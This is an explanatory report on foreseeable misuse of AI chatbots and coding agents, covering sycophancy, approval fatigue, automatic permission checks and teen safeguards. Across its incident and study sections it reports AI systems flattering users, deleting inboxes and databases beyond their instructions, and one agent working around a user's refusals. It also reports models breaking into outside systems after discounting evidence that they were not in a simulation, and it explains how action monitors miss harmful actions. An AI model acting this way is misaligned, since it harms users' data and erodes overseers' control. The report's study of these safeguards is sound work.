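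The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. Software came up in around 40% of all conversations, which lowers the average. An app used mainly for companionship would probably have a much higher average.

These are also shares of conversations, whereas OpenAI's distress figures are shares of people. If every user had 20 conversations a week, a rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations could affect up to 1 in 65 users each week, or far fewer if the same people had many of those conversations. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

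Evidence that something had actually gone wrong was rarer. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some seemed to act on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. But the study had no comparison group, and some of these people might have ended the relationship or believed in the conspiracy without Claude.

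Users usually took an active part, asking "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and rarely objected to the answer. It is not obvious when this becomes misuse. Helping with a difficult message is part of what a chatbot is for, and the study does not treat deferring to its advice as harmful in itself, any more than deferring to a doctor. A provider would not intend for someone to let a chatbot decide nearly everything, but there is no sharp line between that and asking for help.

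The user's eagerness is only part of the explanation. Conversations most often risked distorting reality through *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Research from 2023, cited in the study, found that training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy. Anthropic therefore had good evidence of the danger before it released the models in this study, though a developer in 2022 would have had less. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but that reducing it will not be enough while people keep asking a model to judge for them.

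The problem may be growing. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users may also have complained less about simple failures because models had improved, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of the sample.

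A provider might overlook the problem because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Training models to maximise such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

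People rated their conversations well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. But people who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations above average. A provider that waits for complaints will therefore probably miss users with false beliefs, such as that their neighbours are spies, even though it will hear from users who regret sending a text message.

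## How much control do people hand to AI agents?

Programmers give their AI agents a lot of control, and experienced users give more than beginners. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Anthropic published them to explain why an automated check would replace most permission prompts, so it had a reason to stress how badly the prompts were working. Still, the figures come from records of what people clicked, which are more reliable than their memories.

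### Approvals, rules and bypassed checks

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for a whole task before starting work.

Even people who read every prompt carefully would approve nearly all of them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people skip the reading. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who studied every prompt would approve 99.9% of them, barely less than the 100% approved by someone who never looked. To tell how much attention people pay, we would also need to know whether they reject the dangerous prompts. Users do reject some plans, but they may do so just because they prefer another approach, and they have little reason to disagree with a request to list the files in a folder.

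The 97% also excludes actions that no longer trigger a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Shell commands are typed instructions that can copy, delete or install almost anything on a computer. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that ran a program in a language such as Python. If these are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one.

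Anthropic considers rules that let an agent run Python essentially equivalent to allowing everything, because the agent can write a Python script that deletes a folder or uploads a file. Many programmers will know this. Anyone who allows Python without knowing it has made a use error, because they believe that allowing a single program limits the agent.

Other users switched the checks off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in "bypass" mode, in which the agent does not ask for permission, though a small number of heavy users could account for much of that share. 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once. Clicking "don't ask again" is a much milder choice than using bypass mode.

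These numbers don't measure what the agent could access. Bypass mode carries little risk on a spare computer that holds only copies of files, but much more on a laptop with the passwords to a company's live database.

Even a low rate of dangerous prompts matters when people use an agent heavily. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it and that prompts can number in the dozens or hundreds a day. At 100 prompts a day, if one in 1,000 were dangerous, a programmer would face one every two working weeks.

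Some harmful actions get through manual approval. Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The rate across all sessions is probably far lower, since Anthropic graded only flagged sessions.

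### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

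That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. People who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, but once they switch approvals off, they have to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were paying no more attention.

People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing damage was not among the common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it.

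The experienced users may also be unusual. The data covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People this enthusiastic may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic also points out that the default settings make new users more likely to approve each action, so part of the change may be people finding the setting they wanted.

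Agents become harder to watch as they work for longer, because few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Outside Claude Code, too, Anthropic found that people supervised difficult work less. It sampled about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of all actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

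### What programmers say about permissions

Usage data cannot show what people were thinking when they clicked. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
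| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Most of them therefore choose where to focus their attention. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read files than take other actions, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Most would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%). One interviewee would not let an agent change any settings on their machine.

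These rules are sensible, but people do not always follow them. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, described generating, testing and shipping code without reading it. Another said clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. A third worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

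Careful permissions also fail to prevent some surprises. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several of the agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

The survey probably makes programmers look more careful than they are. It relies on what they report about themselves, and its volunteers came partly from professional contacts and online forums about AI agents, where people may have stronger opinions about permissions than most programmers do.

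### Three losses

Summer Yue works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her computer, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox. In her real inbox, which was larger, it lost the instruction and started deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

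TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent out first and told it to wait, which is more than many users would do. But her instruction was only a sentence in a conversation, and the agent could still delete emails. Read-only access would have protected her inbox even after the agent lost the instruction.

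The same week, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind his online courses, as he explained in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems and keeps a record of what exists. He had left that record on his old computer, so Terraform started building everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to remove only the duplicates.

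He then gave the agent an archive from the old computer. He didn't notice when the agent restored the old record, which listed his real course platform. The agent proposed deleting everything through Terraform, and he let it continue because this seemed logical. It erased two and a half years of student work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the system, found a surviving copy and restored it 24 hours later.

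Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev puts more of the blame on himself for relying too much on the agent. The agent had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent's misreading of a routine task. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the company's cloud provider let a single command erase the backups too, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. A user who relied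 on stepping in when something went wrong would have had little chance to stop this deletion.

Experts at AI companies make setup mistakes too. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the internet during security tests, and that the models broke into real outside systems in four incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but Anthropic also faulted them for discounting evidence that their environment was real.

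### Is "reckless" the right word?

Whether delegation is reckless depends partly on what the user knew, or had been told, about the risk. Of the people in these cases, Grigorev comes closest to recklessness. He let the agent run destructive commands and ignored advice to keep the projects separate. But he had stopped the agent once, limited its task to the duplicates, and believed he had backups. He had not noticed the danger that caused the loss, an old record replacing the new one.

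Yue fits the word less well. "Overconfident" describes her better, because she knew more than most people about how agents fail but thought her instruction would hold.

The usage figures show how much authority people gave, but not what they knew. A programmer who allows all Python commands may or may not understand what that permits. Even a user who knowingly switches off every check is not reckless if the agent can reach only copies of files. "Reckless delegation" is a useful name for one kind of conduct, but it would be wrong to apply it to half of Claude Code's users or a quarter of its sessions.

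### Careless users or sensible supervisors?

The evidence can be read in two ways. People may get tired of prompts and stop paying attention, much like the volunteers in the flight-simulator experiments. Or they may learn that approving every step is a poor use of their time and save their attention for the moments that need it.

The second reading explains a good deal. Programmers look harder at risky requests and reject many plans. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It is reasonable to supervise the agent less closely if it needs less help.

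But even users with a sensible reason to stop approving each step may not catch serious mistakes afterwards. Approval itself worked poorly in two studies. Most of Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command, and in a separate study of 113 people, users explicitly approved most of the actions in which an agent overreached. Neither result shows how well experienced users supervise an agent by watching and interrupting it. The two readings can also describe the same person, who may usually supervise sensibly but stop reading when work is due.

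Three measurements would help to separate them:

| What to measure | If people are careless | If they supervise sensibly |
|---|---|---|
| How often experienced users interrupt harmful actions compared with harmless ones | About equally often | Much more often, and in time |
| Where they switch off permission checks | Anywhere, including live systems | Mostly on isolated machines with working backups |
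| Serious harm on similar tasks as the same people gain experience | Rises | Stays level or falls |

A provider could make the first measurement by planting fake dangerous actions that do nothing in the sessions of volunteers who have switched approvals off. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of all turns. If they also interrupted about 9% of turns with a planted action, their interruptions would offer little protection against serious mistakes. If they stopped 80% of the planted actions before they finished, the case for letting them supervise this way would be much stronger.

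### Agents for everyone

Programmers can often test an agent's work before relying on it, and many keep older versions of their files. People using agents for other work may do neither, especially if the task seems unlikely to need precautions. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others after an agent deleted his files during a page-renumbering task. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of his constitutional law notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

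People with no technical training can now delegate to consumer agents in this way. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers to its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. A Dot can take on a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill for price rises (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the move as part of OpenAI's competition with Meta's agent, Muse.

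Meta's AI agent, Muse, is free for most users, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. If each approved one action a day and one approval in 100,000 was a serious mistake, there would be 100 serious mistakes a day.

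Both companies limit what their agents can do alone. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and that users can let it read their mail without letting it send any. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system called Sentinel that allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Dots users in the US also have to approve purchases.

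Consumers, like programmers, can reduce the number of prompts. When ChatGPT asks to act through a connected app, OpenAI may offer "Allow low-risk actions" or "Always allow" as well as a single approval. "Always allow" is not available for actions that need extra safety review, or to members of workplaces that manage their accounts. Someone at home, with no IT department to help, can therefore grant a standing permission that an office worker with a managed account cannot. Some users want such settings. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user complains about having to confirm routine project-list updates that they always approve.

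Meta vice president Vishal Shah said of the company's agent in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* that people "have to get more and more comfortable with giving it access to more". But 58.9% of the programmers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. A company that encourages users to give its agent more access will find it hard to call wide access misuse, especially under the EU AI Act, where a provider's public statements help define the intended purpose.

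In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the limited first release of Dots would help the company and its users learn how people use them. He also said that Dots needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI credits efficiency improvements for the wider release. The first users chose to pay at least $100 a month, but Dots are now on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, so many employees will have an agent they didn't ask for.

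## Which design changes work when people do not follow the instructions?

For AI agents, the best evidence favours automatic checks over asking users to approve each action, because people miss most dangerous requests when nearly all the others are harmless. The evidence for chatbots is weaker. Outside testers have found that several safeguards fail to switch on, and few studies show whether the ones that do switch on reduce harm.

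The FDA's order of risk controls applies fairly well to AI, but its middle level covers three quite different things: limiting the damage, checking actions automatically and asking the user.

| Order | Kind of control | A real measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the hazard | Claude Code ignores a downloaded project's instruction to switch off permission checks | Users can still switch them off themselves |
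| 2 | Limit the damage | OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a closed-off area | The agent can still ruin files inside that area |
| 3 | Check automatically | A second model reviews Claude Code's actions | The second model misses some |
| 4 | Ask the user | OpenAI's Dots need approval for purchases in the US | People approve without reading |
| 5 | Warn | ChatGPT suggests its tutoring mode to teenagers who ask it to do their homework | People carry on |

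The first measure guards against a mistake that few users would notice. A project downloaded from the internet can include a settings file that could turn off the agent's permission requests. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code still starts the session with manual approval. Read-only access to email, which would have protected Summer Yue's inbox, is a similar measure.

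The closed-off area in the second row is a *sandbox*. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands there, but it has no network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 still needed a decision. A sandbox protects careless and careful users equally, but it takes work to maintain because each new tool needs setting up. Many ordinary tasks also need the network, which the sandbox blocks by default.

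### A second model in place of the user

Anthropic's auto mode automatically checks an agent's actions. The agent may read files and edit the current project without review, but most other actions go to a separate model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block the action, it reviews it again with longer reasoning. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action.

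When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

To compare the check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also ran the check on the same commands:

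| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check blocked 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, because people blocked only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed. That is about 5%, lower than their overall rate. A tired user therefore adds little protection beyond the check.

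People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly may also get through more prompts, which would make the decline look larger than it is.

### The new default and the case for caution

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a prompt asking whether to switch. Large organisations had to opt in at first, but a later version made auto mode the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes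 to live systems themselves.

The experiment is good evidence that the check works better than inattentive approval, but Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also had no project of their own at stake. A programmer who could damage their company's database might read more carefully or be in more of a hurry.

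Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The safety systems may also flag one mode more often than the other. If they flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million auto sessions, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions per million in manual mode and 72 in auto mode. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates, so the overall difference could be larger or smaller than the percentages suggest, or in the opposite direction.

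The check did less well in an earlier test, in March 2026, when Anthropic ran it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

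### What an automatic check cannot know

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher miss rates on deliberately vague requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of work tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files.

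| Product | Out-of-scope actions its check approved | Permitted actions its check blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These figures are weaker evidence about the checks' judgement than they seem, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. A careful human colleague would not have known whose files to delete, though they might have asked. More capable checking models did not reliably help. One cut Claude Code's misses to 1 in 24, but only because it refused to answer, which the product treats as a block. It also blocked far more legitimate work.

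With one added sentence about what the agent could touch, the checks missed far fewer of the same actions (8% to 26%) and blocked less permitted work. When the agents redid the tasks from the start with that sentence included, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

The researchers took those sentences from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Careless users are the least likely to write such sentences. A product could get much of the benefit by asking one question before it starts, such as "Only your own files, or everyone's?" Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual requests, so they may well pay more attention to a question about the whole job.

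### A study in which people did better

Human approval appeared much more effective in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people in the US who did not work in software. In August 2026, each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same 18 actions on a day of travel. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

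Yan compared three designs. The first group approved or refused each of 18 actions. For the second group, a model had already allowed 8 of the actions and left the other 10 to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and opening private information.

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Average prompts | Average time spent |
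|---|---|---|---|
| User approves each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. The second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More than half of the rules group joined after the original random assignment ended, but the pattern was similar without them.

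The rules worked poorly because most postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Even participants who had said before the task that an assistant should never take a particular action approved 24 of the 56 such actions that later came up for approval. For private information, a "never" rule would have stopped all the snooping without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants felt in control under all three designs, so a provider cannot judge a safeguard by asking users how safe they feel.

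Yan's "automatic review" also worked differently from Anthropic's. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three useful actions, including the ride to the airport. The 53.9% therefore also measures human approval and does not contradict Anthropic's 89%.

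### Does the number of bad requests explain the gap?

People's results are harder to compare across the two studies. They blocked 59.6% in one and 13.6% in the other. Bad actions were common in Yan's study, at 7 in 18, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in a whole session. People who keep seeing bad requests have a reason to keep looking for them. The 2005 image-search study found that rarity alone can have a large effect.

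It probably does not explain everything. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% even early on, before a long run of harmless prompts could have worn them down. The studies differed in other ways that would have helped Yan's participants:

- Supervising the assistant was their whole job. Anthropic's testers were doing a coding task, and the flight-simulator experiments found complacency when people had other work to do.
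- They read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages", not computer commands.
- They had just answered questions about whether an assistant should do things nobody had asked for, which may have put them on their guard.

One difference works in the opposite direction, because some of Yan's unrequested actions were harmless or even welcome. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions. To find out how much rarity matters, researchers could give similar people the same long series of prompts and vary only how many are bad. Until then, Anthropic's result is the better guide to everyday use of coding agents, where dangerous requests are presumably rare, while Yan's shows what people can do when the prompts are few and clear.

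### Chatbots that have to guess who is using them

Many chatbot safeguards apply only to teenagers, so they depend on identifying users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the system that ChatGPT uses to estimate a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is active and what they talk about.

The age-prediction system mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults. It classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week, so at that rate about 12 million minors would be classified as adults. The true number is probably smaller, because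 the system does not need to predict the age of teenagers who give their real age when they sign up.

Outside testers got even worse results. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers posed as teenagers on accounts registered to adults. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that they sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week about things like puberty and middle-school homework. No account switched to teen mode, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns of use, but a child could have many conversations in that time.

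ChatGPT has also placed adults in its teenage version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some objected to giving more personal details to correct the mistake. To regain full access, they have to verify their age through an outside company, which may ask for an official ID or a selfie video. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that predictions can change, so an adult may lose full access after months of normal use.

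OpenAI has roughly a billion adult users, so wrongly restricting even 1% of them would affect 10 million people. Lowering the threshold would catch more minors but also restrict more adults. The right balance depends on what the restriction protects. An adult who can't read explicit fiction for a day loses little, but having to show an ID to discuss one's health may be a serious burden.

### Crisis responses, parental alerts and reminders

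Common Sense Media was already testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI launched the teenage version in August 2026, so it repeated many of the same prompts afterwards. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a referral to help. In those cases, ChatGPT named a crisis hotline 33% of the time before the launch and 23% after, and referred the user to a specific medical or mental health professional 68% of the time before and 58% after. But after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, and it still refused explicit sexual roleplay.

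OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new version may not have caused the decline. Referrals are also an imperfect measure of safety, since Adam Raine died despite the many that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave him. A better study would follow users to see whether they contacted anyone.

Parents who link their account to their child's are supposed to get an alert when a conversation suggests serious danger. Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen new linked accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on each for five minutes to an hour, but no alert arrived. Its longer tests, on accounts with weeks of such conversations, produced four alerts. Two arrived within an hour of the first serious disclosure, one after three hours, and one after three days.

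OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That may explain some failures but not all, because some accounts had been linked for longer. A later test by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate found that alerts varied across four countries, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

More alerts would not always be better. One of the fictional teenagers in Common Sense Media's test lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have put a real child in her position in more danger.

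Parental controls also reach only the families that set them up. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that such controls do not help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Consumer Reports notes that children can also get around them by opening a second account or using ChatGPT without logging in.

The homework controls show how little a reminder does when students can still get the answers. Parents can set hours during which ChatGPT starts new chats as a tutor by adding "@study" to the child's messages. When testers deleted that prefix, ChatGPT completed every assignment. In 80 tests with tutoring off, a reminder about it appeared 91% of the time, and ChatGPT did the homework every time. The testers always continued despite the reminders, so these results do not show how many real students would stop and study.

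ChatGPT may also remind teenagers to take a break. There is little public evidence on whether this works. OpenAI could find out by showing the reminders to a random half of the teenagers who chat for hours and comparing how long each half continues. It would also need to count later sessions, since a user might close the app and return two minutes later.

### When a safeguard gets in the way

A safeguard protects only the people who leave it on. A rough measure of its value is:

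protection = share of users who keep it on × share of harmful actions it stops

A check that misses more harmful actions can still stop more of them overall if fewer users switch it off. In the March tests of Anthropic's automatic check, the quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of real harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second stage raised the misses to 17% but cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4%. If interruptions led 30% of users to switch off the first stage when it ran alone, it would stop about 65% of harmful actions. The full check would stop about 79% if 5% of users switched it off. Both switch-off rates are invented, and a provider would have to measure its own.

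People abandon safeguards that interrupt them too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt had not made clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. Because these are all reports of damage, they cannot show how often people switch off prompts without trouble.

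Even employees of an AI company take such shortcuts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python". One user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with all the checks off. Anthropic's auto mode now suspends broad rules like these while its check is running, so a shortcut that someone took months ago does not disable the check. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

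Fewer interruptions should reduce the temptation to ignore the instructions. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, 3 stopped to wait for a person under its automatic check, compared with 720 under manual approval. The check refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee security or examine what happens inside the sandbox.

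The remaining prompts could be more useful. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether the user can undo an action. They also want a clearer way to say no, because an agent that cannot do something one way will often try another. A user who denies access to a password file may mean "not that file" or "nothing that needs my password", and a "Deny" button does not distinguish between the two. For actions that can be undone, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

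A better safeguard can also encourage people to take more risks. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents work for hours without supervision. In the experiment, people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. If the check led users to give their agents so much more work that dangerous attempts rose eightfold, the benefit would disappear. A provider therefore needs to track serious harm per user as well as per action, because harm per user can rise even as harm per action falls.

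## How should foreseeable misuse enter a safety case and a release decision?

A safety case should cover the people who will use the product, including those who skip warnings and approve requests without reading them. An argument that holds only if everyone follows the instructions can't justify a release to millions of people, because some of them won't. AI companies have started to publish documents that resemble safety cases, but these concentrate on catastrophes such as biological weapons. Losing a department's files because a customer gave an agent too much access is far less severe.

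### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety once meant following fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) reports that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question that approach, because the rules did not push companies to assess their systems comprehensively. In a safety case, the developer must explain why the system is safe enough, and reviewers assume it is unsafe until the explanation convinces them. Nuclear and rail regulators now use safety cases when deciding whether to grant a licence.

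| Part | What it contains | Example for an office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What "safe enough" means | The agent will carry out fewer than a set number of unwanted destructive actions a day |
| Argument | Smaller claims that together support the main one | The agent rarely proposes such actions, and an automatic check stops most of them |
| Evidence | Facts that support each smaller claim | Usage logs, tests with planted commands, incident reports |
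| Assumptions | What has to stay true | Users leave the check on |
| Conditions of use | The version, users and settings covered | This version, on office accounts, with these tools |

A developer can easily leave foreseeable misuse out of the last row. Buhl and colleagues let a developer declare some uses, such as medical diagnosis, out of scope, but add that the safety case may need to explain how the developer will prevent them. That explanation is essential for careless use. A provider that declares full computer access out of scope but supplies a switch that grants it is like a device maker that narrows its product's intended use by rewriting the manual. The safety case should cover any readily predictable use unless the provider can actually block it.

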